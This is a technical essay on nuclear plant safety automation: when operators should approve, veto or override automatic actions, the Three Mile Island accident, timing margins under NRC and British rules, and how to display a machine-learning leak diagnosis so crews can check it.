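| Shut the reactor down | A measured quantity crossed its limit on at least two channels | The rods are in and reactor power is falling | Water covers the fuel and a steam generator is removing heat |
| Isolate B | Level and radiation are abnormal in B and normal in A | Steam flow from B and feedwater flow to B have stopped | A's level responds normally to feedwater, and A is cooling the reactor |
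| Stop emergency injection | The coolant is well below its boiling point, and its pressure and level are steady or rising | Injection flow has fallen to zero | Pressure and level hold with the pumps off |

In consent mode, the operator must answer the first question before the action. In automatic mode, she should start with the other two, because a stuck valve or a loss of cooling is urgent whatever triggered the action. She can then work out whether the plant needed the action, which she must do before reversing it.

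The first two questions also match the two ways a hidden defect can make a digital safety system fail. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) deals with common-cause failures, in which one defect disables several supposedly redundant parts at once. Such a defect can stop a safety function from working or start an action that plant conditions did not require. When a plant relies on operators to make up for such a failure, NRC reviewers consider whether the displays and controls the operators need could fail from the same cause. The swapped radiation monitors in the running example would fail a test of this kind.

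### Why shutdown rarely needs approval

There is reason to shut down a reactor without waiting for approval because speed matters and an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. The decision also doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Inserting the control rods is right whether the reactor is losing water through a broken pipe, a leaking tube or a stuck valve, and it leaves the crew almost everything they will need later.

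A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. Radioactive material in the fuel gives off heat equal to about 6% or 7% of full power just after the control rods go in, and more than 1% an hour later. In a large reactor, that heat is enough to melt the fuel if the crew cannot remove it.

In some chemical plants, stopping equipment can be dangerous. If operators stop the stirrer in a vessel where a reaction gives off heat, unreacted chemicals can build up and then react all at once. Designers of such a plant have to work out a safe shutdown sequence before letting a machine start it without approval.

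The actions that follow a reactor shutdown depend on a diagnosis, and actions other than isolation can also do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Lowering the reactor's pressure slows a tube leak, but it also lowers the coolant's boiling point. If the crew lowers the pressure too far before the coolant has cooled, the coolant boils, and the steam makes level readings misleading and can interrupt natural circulation. The crew may have to use a relief valve to lower the pressure, and if that valve sticks open, the reactor has a second leak.

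Stopping emergency injection is the most delicate of these actions. During a tube leak, the injection pumps keep the reactor's pressure above the pressure in B, which drives water through the damaged tube. The crew eventually has to stop the pumps or B will overfill. But if the reactor is instead losing water through a stuck valve, stopping them can uncover the fuel. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back injection while the reactor was losing water this way.

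### Three Mile Island, step by step

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped, and the plant's automatic systems responded correctly. The turbine shut down. The steam generators were receiving less water, so they removed less heat from the reactor, and its pressure rose. Within seconds, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam, and the protection system shut the reactor down.

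As the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp on the panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. The lamp was wired to the valve's command signal, so it showed only that the signal to open had stopped. Temperature sensors in the pipe beyond the valve read high, but the operators expected high readings there because the valve had leaked for some time before the accident.

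About two minutes after the start, low pressure triggered the emergency injection pumps, which began to force water into the reactor. The water level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam at the top they would lose control of the pressure. At about four and a half minutes, they stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other.

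The pressuriser level reading was probably accurate, but with a valve open at the top of the pressuriser, it no longer indicated how much water the reactor held. Coolant was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser while the total amount of water fell. The panel did not directly show how much water was over the fuel, but its pressure and temperature readings together indicated the loss. Pressure kept falling while the temperature stayed roughly constant, until the coolant reached its boiling point.

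For more than an hour, the large coolant pumps cooled the fuel by pushing a mixture of water and steam through the reactor. When the pumps began to shake, the crew switched off two at 73 minutes and the other two at 100 minutes to protect them, and the fuel then began to uncover. A supervisor from the incoming shift suspected the relief valve, and at about 2 hours 20 minutes the crew closed a second valve in the same line. This stopped the leak, but the crew did not restore a strong injection flow for about another hour. Roughly half of the reactor core melted.

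The crew had in effect answered all three questions wrongly. They judged from one reading that the plant did not need the injection. They took a lamp as proof that the relief valve had responded. And they believed the plant was safe, or at least in no danger of losing its water, although two readings on the panel together indicated that the coolant was boiling.

### Procedures and displays after the accident

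At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, most emergency procedures were written for particular events, so a crew had to identify the event before it could choose the right procedure. US plants later adopted symptom-based procedures, which start from what the instruments show. A crew that doesn't know why the reactor is losing water can still follow steps that keep the fuel covered and cooled. The procedures also set conditions for stopping emergency water injection. Typically, the coolant must be below its boiling point by a stated margin, a steam generator must be available to remove heat, reactor pressure must be stable or rising, and the pressuriser level must be above a minimum. At Three Mile Island, only the pressuriser level condition was clearly met.

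US regulations changed the displays as well. HFES, the human factors society, lists section 50.34(f) of the federal nuclear regulations among the rules it wants kept. For the plants it covers, this section requires a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, instruments that warn of inadequate fuel cooling, and a display that brings together the few readings that define the plant's safety. Control rooms now commonly show how far the coolant is from boiling, which operators in 1979 had to work out from pressure and temperature. The NRC continues to revise its guidelines for reviewing control-room displays, most recently in an edition by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026).

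### How much the accident says about overrides

Designers often cite Three Mile Island as a reason to stop operators from interfering with automatic safety systems. The accident does show that a trained crew can defeat a correct automatic action within minutes, and that operators can follow a rule learned in training (keep the pressuriser from filling) despite contrary evidence on the panel. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, cutting back injection when faced with the same kind of stuck valve. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was not damaged because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power.

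Neither event supports a general ban on overrides. Crews correctly stop injection after false starts and during tube leaks, but those cases don't lead to well-known accident reports. Counting the overrides that ended badly therefore can't show how often overrides are wrong. A ban would also make a tube leak worse, because the crew has to stop injection to keep steam generator B from overfilling.

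The accident is even weaker evidence about learned diagnostic systems. The automatic system in 1979 did not propose a diagnosis, so the crew had none to accept too readily. The operators wrongly rejected a correct action, whereas a verifier given a false report about B is more likely to approve a wrong one. A design has to guard against both errors. Better instruments help with both, but removing the operator's power to override helps only with the rejection of correct actions.

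### Time available and time required

Even a good check is useless if it finishes after the damage is done, so engineers compare the time available with the time required. The time available is how long the action can be delayed before it is too late, which engineers calculate from the physics of the event. The time required is how long the crew needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act.

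The comparison matters most for credited operator actions, which are the actions that the safety analysis relies on to show that a plant can survive a given accident. If the analysis assumes that the crew isolates B within 20 minutes, the owner has to show that crews can do it. An action that helps but isn't part of the analysis needs no such proof.

The main US guidance is the human factors chapter of the plan that NRC staff use to review licence applications (NRC, 2016). The applicant breaks the action into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, and estimates how long each takes, including time spent talking and walking. The sequence may use only the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work during the event, and the applicant must assume the smallest crew that the plant's rules permit.

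The applicant then adds a margin for uncertainty. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin equal to the time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible error. If the margin between time available and time required is less than about 30 minutes, reviewers look more closely and expect the applicant to confirm the estimate by at least two methods. People who did not make the original estimate should do this, to expose hidden assumptions.

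The last step before approval is a timed trial with real crews in a simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a design that suits the average crew can fail with a slow one. If crews cannot meet it, the NRC tells applicants to consider automation. For manual actions after a fire, separate NRC guidance also calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible.

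Afterwards, the owner has to maintain the crews' ability to perform the action. Changes in equipment, procedures or training can lengthen the time required, so the owner needs a way to monitor that time for as long as the safety analysis relies on the action.

### Standards and 30-minute rules

A separate US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, covers the same comparison. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. It gives criteria and methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of manual actions.

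Older editions set minimum time intervals that, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, a plant's design had to allow before its safety analysis could credit an operator. Designers could use the criteria to decide whether an action could be left to a person or had to be automatic. The intervals were never meant as guidance on how fast crews should act, and using them as training targets would be a mistake. The NRC also warns that the intervals in the 1994 edition were validated on analogue controls and may not be accurate for digital ones. This warning applies even more strongly to verifiers, because no one in 1994 was measuring how long it takes to read and test a machine's diagnosis.

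An applicant who uses the 2019 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8 in a new application should explain how the method meets the NRC's criteria, because the human factors chapter of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* cites the 1994 edition. The 2016 revision of that chapter is the latest on the NRC's revision list, though the NRC last reviewed the list in March 2021.

Some countries use a fixed period instead. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a design assumption that automatic systems should protect the plant for the first 30 minutes without help from the crew. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* treats operator action within the 30 minutes, and deviations from the assumption, as separate matters for assessment. Germany has a similar 30-minute rule. These rules limit when a designer may rely on operator action, but they do not prohibit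 the crew from acting sooner.

This British period runs from the start of the event, while the 30 minutes in the NRC guidance is the gap between the time available for an action and the time required to complete it. An action that the crew must complete by minute 50 and can complete by minute 35 passes the British test, but would still get a closer review in the United States because its margin is only 15 minutes.

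Designers also have to decide which human actions deserve this scrutiny. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* that US applicants identify these actions through risk calculations and analysis of the accidents that the plant must withstand. They report criticism that the NRC's method for scaling these reviews is too conservative. The method can also miss actions that score low in the risk calculation but are still critical, such as calibration or returning valves to position after a test. Reconnecting the radiation monitors in the tube-leak example is one such action. The technician has no time limit for it, but a mistake can make a check ineffective even if the crew later completes that check on time.

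### A 20-minute budget for isolating B

Suppose the crew has 20 minutes from when the machine reports a leak in B until water could reach B's steam line. All figures here are illustrative. The slow crews take 1.6 times as long as the average for every step.

| Step | Average crew (minutes) | Slow crew (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 2 | 3.2 |
| Read the proposal | 3 | 4.8 |
| Check the instruments | 4 | 6.4 |
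| Confer with the supervisor | 3 | 4.8 |
| Isolate B | 2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 14 | 22.4 |

The average crew finishes in 14 minutes, with six minutes to spare. The slow crew finishes 2.4 minutes too late, so consent mode fails, even though the average alone would suggest that crews have enough time. Adding a margin for error tightens the limit. If a crew that closes a wrong valve needs four minutes to notice and correct it, every crew has to finish in less than 16 minutes. For the slow crews to do that, the average has to fall to less than 10 minutes.

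The budget also shows that a proposal may save little time. The message appears in minute 5, so a verifier who takes 12 minutes to check it decides at minute 17, five minutes later than the operator who diagnosed the leak unaided. The proposal saves time only if the verifier approves it before minute 12. A full check is worthwhile for other reasons, but the designer should compare its duration with the time the crew would need unaided, and should let the operator use evidence she has already gathered.

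### Comparing the remedies

Issuing the proposal sooner gives every crew more time. If the machine reported the leak three minutes earlier, the slow crews would isolate B 0.6 minutes before the deadline. Keeping the four-minute margin would require a report more than 6.4 minutes earlier, but the first alarm sounded only five minutes before the original message. An earlier diagnosis also rests on less evidence, so it will be wrong more often. A preliminary warning that some tube may be leaking is more realistic, because the crew can start comparing A and B before the machine identifies either one.

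Removing some checks can also save time, but removing the four-minute instrument check would not save enough. The slow crews would still need exactly 16 minutes, and they must take less than 16. Worse, they would then approve whatever the machine reports. It is better to shorten the other steps. Suppose that a shorter message takes one minute to read, the supervisor follows the check as it happens so that conferring takes one minute, and a single command closes all the valves on B in one minute. The average then falls to nine minutes and the slow crews need 14.4, including the full instrument check.

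Veto mode guarantees that a correct isolation happens on time. With a delay of 15 minutes and one minute for the valves to close, B is isolated at minute 16 even if nobody answers. The average crew reaches its decision at minute 12 and can still stop a mistake. The slow crews decide at minute 19.2, more than four minutes after the valves began to close, so for them veto mode works like automatic mode with a 15-minute delay.

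In automatic mode, the system isolates B after one minute. If the leak is actually in A, the slow crews discover this at 19.2 minutes, then have to reopen B and isolate A. Each operation takes 3.2 minutes, so they finish at 25.6 minutes, well past the deadline if A fills as fast as B would have. The average crew would finish at 16 minutes.

The next table gives the slow crews' results, in minutes from the original time of the proposal. It assumes that the comparison that reveals a wrong diagnosis also shows the crew that A is leaking.

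| Arrangement | If B is leaking, B isolated at | If A is leaking, A isolated at |
|---|---|---|
| Original consent mode | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Proposal three minutes earlier | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| No instrument check | 16.0 | Unknown, since the crew approves the wrong isolation |
| Shorter steps, full instrument check | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Veto mode, 15-minute delay | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| Automatic mode | 1.0 | 25.6 |

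Veto and automatic mode solve the timing problem when the machine's proposed action is correct, but make it worse when the action is wrong. A wrong action also affects the plant for longer in automatic mode, where the crew loses its clean cooling route almost from the start, than in veto mode, where the crew loses it only from minute 15.

On these figures, the designer should keep consent mode and shorten the steps. If trials show that real crews can't confer in a minute, the designer should next try to make more time available. Conventional logic could stop the feedwater to either generator when its level gets too high. If this delayed overfilling by seven minutes, the deadline would move to minute 27, and even the original slow crews would meet it, since they need 22.4 minutes plus a four-minute margin. Because the logic responds to each generator's level separately, it would help whether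 or not the machine had identified the right one. Veto mode is the next option after that. Automatic isolation is hard to justify unless the time available is too short for any useful check or the diagnosis has proved very reliable.

Whether a safety analysis may credit the crew's action is a separate question. A 20-minute limit is shorter than the British 30-minute period, so a designer in Britain would need automatic protection or a specific justification. In the United States, reviewers would examine a margin of a few minutes more closely. If the analysis relies on the crew because the digital system has failed, the owner cannot count on that system's message as the starting point for the crew's response time.

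### Rules for overriding an action

An override is a decision to stop, reverse or reduce an action the machine has taken. Who has the legal authority to order one is separate from how to do it safely. The rules below follow from the differences between the actions and from what went wrong in 1979. They are a starting point for a plant's own procedures and do not come from a regulator.

1. Make it easier to start a safe-state action than to stop one. Any operator at the controls should be able to shut down the reactor on suspicion. Stopping injection or reopening an isolated generator should require evidence that the plant no longer needs the action.
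2. Write the stopping conditions in advance, and base them on at least two different kinds of measurement. A high pressuriser level alone should never be enough to stop injection. Two sensors of the same level do not count as two kinds, since both would have misled the crew at Three Mile Island.
3. If the conditions are not met, leave the action running, unless the procedure names a greater danger from letting it continue. A tube leak is such a case, because injection fills B. The crew then needs a deadline for deciding as well as a set of conditions.
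4. Reduce the action before removing it, where the equipment allows. A crew that stops one of two injection pumps and watches the pressure learns whether the plant can do without the second.
5. Say aloud which reading would prove the override wrong, and give one person the job of watching it. After stopping injection, that reading might be the coolant's margin to boiling.
6. Let an override hold against the diagnostic system but not against the protection system. A learned system should not close B again after the crew has reopened it. A new demand for emergency cooling should still get through.

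The last rule is consistent with how NRC reviewers treat equipment shared by several systems, where commands needed for safety and protection come first. But some components have more than one safe position, and the reviewers consider whether the priority scheme covers all of those positions. B's steam valve, for example, traps radioactivity when closed and lets B remove heat when open. If a fixed rule always gave priority to closing it, the crew could not recover from a wrong isolation.

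Override controls also have to work when the machine fails. The NRC gives the example of connecting manual controls downstream of the equipment that a common-cause failure could affect. For B's valves, this means the signal from the operator's switch should bypass the computer that may have sent the wrong command.

### Restoring an action after a mistaken override

A crew that discovers it has wrongly stopped a safe-state action should normally restore the action before investigating. If the coolant's margin to boiling shrinks after the crew stops injection, the operator should restart the pumps at full flow without waiting to find out where the water is going. The crew can reduce the flow again once the stopping conditions are met.

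The operator should not assume that the machine will restart the emergency injection pumps. On many plants, resetting the injection signal also blocks automatic restart until the crew re-arms it, so the pumps stay off unless somebody starts them. The display should show that the block is in force, and the procedure should specify which reading requires a manual restart.

Undoing a wrong isolation takes more care, because the order of the steps matters. If the crew has isolated B and then finds the leak in A, it has to reopen B and confirm that steam is flowing from it before closing A. Closing A first would leave the reactor with no steam generator to remove its heat. The conventional logic in the running example already prevents that mistake.

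The crew also has to find out what the machine has already done. Park and colleagues note that when automation fails during operation, operators have to understand its actions before they can correct the problem by hand, which can reduce their situation awareness and complicate the response. A plain list of the commands the machine has sent, with the time and measured result of each, shortens this step. Without this list, an operator who reopens B's main steam valve may not notice that the machine has also stopped B's feedwater, and the generator would soon boil dry.

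Restoring an action late does not return the plant to its earlier state. At Three Mile Island, the operators briefly restarted a coolant pump almost three hours into the accident, and the water that reached the overheated fuel shattered part of it. After restoring any action, the crew therefore has to go through the three questions again with fresh readings, starting with whether the fuel is covered and cooled.

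## Presenting a machine diagnosis so that operators can check it

The 20-minute limit for isolating generator B leaves an average crew four minutes to check the instruments. How much an operator can check in that time depends on what her screen shows. If it shows only "tube leak in B, 96%", she has to find the relevant readings herself, and she may look only for those that support the diagnosis. Designers have paid less attention to how the screen presents a diagnosis than to how accurate the diagnosis is. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that most studies treat the output as a single answer and include little about how operators would use it.

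### How a machine ranks faults

A typical learned diagnostic system takes in recent readings from the plant, such as pressures, levels, flows and radiation. Software rescales them so that a pressure in bar and a level in per cent fall within similar numerical ranges. A trained model then calculates a score for every fault on a fixed list. These faults are rare in real plants, so engineers train the model mostly on simulator runs, adjusting its weights until the right fault usually gets the highest score. The software converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100 and lists the faults from highest to lowest.

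The result resembles a calculation that an operator could do by hand. Suppose radiation in the condenser has shown that a tube is leaking, and A and B are equally likely to be the source. Each further reading multiplies the odds that the leak is in B by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that reading if B is leaking divided by its probability if A is leaking. If the radiation monitor on B's steam line reads high while A's reads close to normal, and this is 500 times as probable with a leak in B as with one in A, the odds become 500 to 1 for B (all figures in this example are illustrative).

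The percentage on the screen depends on what the model learned in training. A confidence of 96% means that the model scores fault B far above the others on the list. Engineers can't assume that 96% of such diagnoses are right until they have compared the percentages with the model's accuracy on cases outside its training data.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

Now suppose that A is leaking and that the monitor on B's steam line has drifted upwards. A's monitor reads only slightly above normal. While the reactor runs, its water contains a radioactive form of nitrogen that makes a leak easy to detect, but the nitrogen decays within a minute or two of shutdown. The water levels and feedwater flows are 20 times more probable with a leak in A than in B. The model divides the ratio of 500 for B by the ratio of 20 for A and gets odds of 25 to 1 for B, a probability of 96%.

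The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio of 500 assumes that the monitors work. In a simulator, they fail only if somebody programs a fault. If one monitor in 20 could read falsely high, the ratio could be at most 20, the two pieces of evidence would cancel out, and the machine should report even odds. Cho and Lee list faulty instruments and differences between simulator and plant data among the barriers to using diagnostic models in real plants.

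They also warn that models may behave unpredictably in situations outside their training. Suppose the reactor is losing water through a heat exchanger into another cooling system, a fault that is not on the list. The percentages must still add up to 100, so one of the listed faults ranks first, possibly by a wide margin. The "cannot tell" message in the running example will not appear unless designers add a separate test for readings that fit none of the listed faults.

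Two faults at once cause a similar problem. A list of 80 single faults yields 3,160 possible pairs, and engineers rarely simulate them all. If a tube leaks in generator A while a stuck valve sends too much feedwater to generator B, the levels in both rise. A model that can report only one fault may report one in B, with no indication that A needs attention. The drifted monitor is also a double fault, one in the plant and one in the instruments.

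Engineers can catch some of these cases by measuring how badly the readings fit together. For two readings *x* and *y*, one such measure is

conflict = log [ *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*) / *P*(*x* and *y*) ].

Readings that come from the same fault usually occur together, which makes the value negative. In the example, the model expects the high reading on B in about 50% of tube leaks and the filling pattern in A in about 53%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 26% of leaks. The model expects them together in only 2.6%, a tenth of that, so the value is positive. From the same readings, the model gives B a probability of 96%, and an operator who sees only that percentage has no warning that the combination is unusual.

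### Evidence that does not depend on the monitor

To expose a wrong diagnosis, the operator needs evidence that the original fault has left intact. With a drifted radiation monitor, the best quick evidence is the balance of water in each generator:

leak = gain in water + steam out − feedwater in.

Suppose that several minutes after the shutdown, each generator receives 20 kilograms of feedwater and gives off 20 kilograms of steam every second. The amount of water in B stays the same, so nothing is leaking into it. A gains 25 kilograms of water a second, which must be coming from the reactor. If the tubes in both generators are well covered, the operator can test this by briefly stopping the feedwater to both. B then loses 20 kilograms a second, while A still gains 5.

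This evidence also has weaknesses. Steam bubbles in the generators collapse when the turbine stops, so both water levels drop at first and take a few minutes to become informative. Steam flow is hard to measure after a shutdown because most meters infer it from a pressure drop that varies with the square of the flow. At 3% of full flow, the pressure drop is only about 0.1% of its full value. The operator can instead compare A with B, since both normally supply the same steam header at about the same pressure. A faulty feedwater meter on A could also look like a leak, which is a reason to stop the feedwater and watch the level.

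Chemistry samples provide evidence that doesn't depend on the steam-line monitors. A technician draws water from each generator and tests it in a laboratory for radioactivity or for boron, which is dissolved in the water of pressurised-water reactors to help control the chain reaction. A high result for A and a low one for B would show that A is leaking. But sampling can take longer than the 20 minutes available, and on some plants the sample lines close automatically during an emergency. The crew should therefore request samples at the first sign of a leak and use the results to confirm or correct a decision it may already have made. A technician can get a faster but less precise result by taking a portable radiation meter to the steam lines.

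Explaining the machine's diagnosis does not help in the same way. A common method is to change or remove each reading in turn and calculate how much the score changes. For the wrong diagnosis of B, this method would identify B's radiation monitor as the main reason. The explanation would be accurate, since that reading did produce the score, but the operator would still be relying on the drifted monitor. The same would be true if she then opened a graph of the monitor's recent readings. A language model could turn the explanation into a fluent paragraph without adding any evidence.

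Designers can make better use of the same calculation by showing what the diagnosis would be without its main evidence. If the software leaves out the radiation monitors, the odds in the example become 20 to 1 for A, or 95%. From a line such as "without radiation monitors: leak in A", the operator can see that the diagnosis depends on those monitors and where to look next. This works only if some of the remaining readings help distinguish A from B. Crews also miss a larger share of wrong proposals when they rely on the same instruments as the machine, so designers need to know which readings share a power supply, calibration or technician.

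### A worked display

Cho and Lee of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology presented a diagnostic display at PSAM 18, a risk assessment conference, in July 2026. They started from the mistakes operators could make at each stage and chose information to prevent them. The display includes the results of signal checks because an operator may misread a faulty sensor. It also gives reasons for the diagnosis, since she may confuse one cause with another, and shows how long remains before an automatic shutdown, since she may misjudge the time available.

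The display has seven areas. A bar along the top holds the buttons for the plant's main displays, and the decision-support button lights up when the system detects something abnormal. A second bar switches between diagnosis and response. Below these, a yellow panel shows the leading diagnosis as a procedure number and a name. Another panel shows the time left before shutdown, coloured by urgency. A plant diagram uses red, orange and yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A verification panel shows whether each condition for entering the procedure is true or false and lists any instrument faults. The seventh area shows current values and graphs for whatever the operator selects in the other panels, so she can investigate a doubt without leaving the screen.

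The table compares this layout with what an operator would need in order to check the proposal to isolate B.

| What the operator needs | Cho and Lee's layout | For the tube leak |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Yellow panel | "Leak in B", with the time of the diagnosis |
| Rival diagnoses | A list with confidence levels, after a click on the diagnosis | "Leak in A" on the screen from the start |
| Readings for the diagnosis | Coloured plant diagram, with values and graphs on request | B's radiation monitor, marked as the main support |
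| Readings against it | No separate area | Level and feedwater flow in A, beside those in B |
| Procedure entry conditions | True or false for each condition | The instrument that decides each condition |
| Instrument faults | Grey entries, only when the software finds a fault | Checks passed, failed and not possible |
| Time margin | Time until automatic shutdown | Time until water reaches the steam line of A or B |
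| Whether the case lies within tested conditions | Not included | A warning that the tests contained no such combination |

The most important change is to show the rival diagnoses by default. Cho and Lee include them because different faults can produce overlapping symptoms, but the operator has to click on the diagnosis to see them. A button in the same panel takes her directly to the procedure, so in a hurry she could go from "leak in B" to the steps for isolating B without seeing A mentioned. Showing both generators side by side takes little space, since radiation, level and feedwater flow for each make only six numbers.

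Entry conditions are an independent check on the diagnosis only if they use different instruments. They can look independent even when they are not, because engineers wrote them into the procedure long before anyone built the diagnostic system. If the condition for isolating B is a high reading on B's steam line, the drifted monitor satisfies it, and the table appears to confirm the mistake. A related problem arises if the display shows instrument faults only when the software finds one. Operators then cannot tell whether an empty space means that the monitor passed its check or that the software could not check it.

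The time panel needs changing for a different reason. Cho and Lee designed the display for abnormal conditions before a shutdown, but in the example, the tube leak has already shut the reactor down when the proposal appears. The deadline that matters then is when one of the generators will overfill. The panel should show a time for each generator, since showing one only for B would presuppose that the diagnosis is correct.

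The software can check whether a case lies within tested conditions by comparing the current readings with the cases engineers used in testing, and warn operators when even the closest case differs greatly. It has to compare combinations of readings, because a high radiation reading on B and a rising level in A each occur in ordinary tube leaks, and checking each against its usual range would find nothing wrong. Designers also have to decide what the software does after a warning. It could withhold the proposal, or keep the list of possible faults and remove the percentages, which test results no longer support.

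Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display on operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Until then, their claims that it reduces mental effort and strengthens awareness are design aims. The closest evidence from people is an older experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, summarised in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024). In it, 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The system cut their errors and their decision time by 25% each. The result is encouraging for displays that help people choose a procedure, but it comes from students using a different system. To use Cho and Lee's display, a plant would also have to meet NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room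 displays.

### Showing the machine's reasoning and its effects

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. Human factors specialists usually mean that operators can observe the automation's goals, activities and effects. In fields such as network design and remote control, a transparent technology is one that people see through, as if they were working directly on the task.

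Skraaning and colleagues show the danger of the second meaning with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the nose down. They cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that MCAS was deliberately made nearly invisible to pilots. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The pilots could not easily see what was pushing the nose down, and they had no reason to suspect the sensor reading that triggered it. An operator would be in a similar position if a machine isolated B because of a drifted monitor and the screen showed only that the valves had closed.

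A verifier needs to see both how the machine works and what it is doing to the plant. A display can show, for example, that B's radiation monitor outweighed the water levels in the diagnosis, which helps the operator judge the diagnosis before she approves it. If it also shows that B's steam valves are closed, its feedwater has stopped and A is carrying all the heat, she can see whether the equipment responded. The plant's response can also provide new evidence about the diagnosis.

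If B has the leak, its level should keep rising after it is isolated, with no feedwater entering and no steam leaving. If B's level stays flat while A needs hardly any feedwater, the machine has probably identified the wrong generator. Designers can show these predictions on the screen before the operator approves the isolation, and also show that A will then be the only route for removing heat. She then knows which readings would suggest the diagnosis is wrong, which she could not learn from an explanation of the model's internal weights.

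Transparency has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The best-known framework, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, comes from military research on computer agents and recommends showing what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this framework and found mixed results. Task performance improved in some experiments but did not follow the predictions in others. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Experimenters had also turned the framework into quite different displays. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to regard the framework as validated.

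### The Halden experiments with licensed crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested transparency in conditions much closer to a real control room. Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. In the first two experiments, the displays showed what the automation attached to individual components was doing. This automation included controllers, protections, automatic programs, and interlocks, which block a command when the conditions for it are wrong. Such automation can hide faults, as Bainbridge warned, and crews performed better when the displays showed its activity.

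In the third experiment, the automation took over executing procedures, so it controlled the operation of the plant and not just single components. Separate displays presented it as an agent with its own activities. The benefits from the first two experiments did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson still recommend transparency for component automation, but they advise caution in extending it to automation that acts as an agent.

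The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so either could explain why the benefit disappeared. Operators can read the state of a controller next to the valve it moves, but an agent display is an additional thing to watch that may draw their attention away from the plant. The three experiments did not isolate this possible explanation. Failing to find a benefit also does not prove that there is none.

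For the tube leak, the results support showing information about automation next to the equipment it affects. If the machine has stopped B's feedwater, the crew should see this beside B's level and flow, as well as on the diagnostic screen. A system that diagnoses leaks and proposes isolation is more like the agent in the third experiment than like a valve controller, so designers who want to rely on its explanations should test them with crews rather than assume that the good results from the first two experiments apply.

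### The formaldehyde plant trial

The chemical industry provides a larger trial of AI guidance, though with much less experienced participants. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers, divided equally into four groups, run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The first two groups used paper procedures, and the second also had alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had these too, plus an AI system that suggested a short list of steps and specific control values.

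After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each participant worked alone through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, an automatic pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the power of a pump. In the third, a temperature controller in the heat recovery section failed, and they had to keep the reactor from overheating amid a flood of alarms.

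Amazu and colleagues first published participants' ratings of the support they had received. Participants clearly preferred coloured alarms, but there was little sign that AI made the procedures seem more helpful to them. In the second scenario, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated their procedures higher than people with AI did, but this comparison is hard to interpret because some of those with AI hardly used the procedures they were rating. The conference paper *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* also compared paper with digital procedures, in 46 people. Those with paper had slightly better situation awareness and preferred their format, so moving instructions to a screen is not an improvement in itself.

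Abbas and colleagues compared the screen group with the AI group, 47 people in all. People with AI reacted to and recovered from faults faster, followed the prescribed actions more closely, and opened fewer plant diagrams. They also reported a lower workload. But the final outcomes for the plant, such as a safe state, a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. AI support also helped less during the alarm flood, when the work was hardest. People with AI then became less accurate, reported more workload, and had trouble following the suggestions precisely. The published plots use normalised scales, so they do not show how many seconds or errors the AI saved.

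Physical measurements give some support to the finding on workload. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 41 participants. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in participants with AI than in those without it, a statistically significant difference, and smaller pupils usually indicate less mental effort. But pupils also respond to light, and participants with AI spent much of their time looking at a different part of the screen, which may have affected the result. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups.

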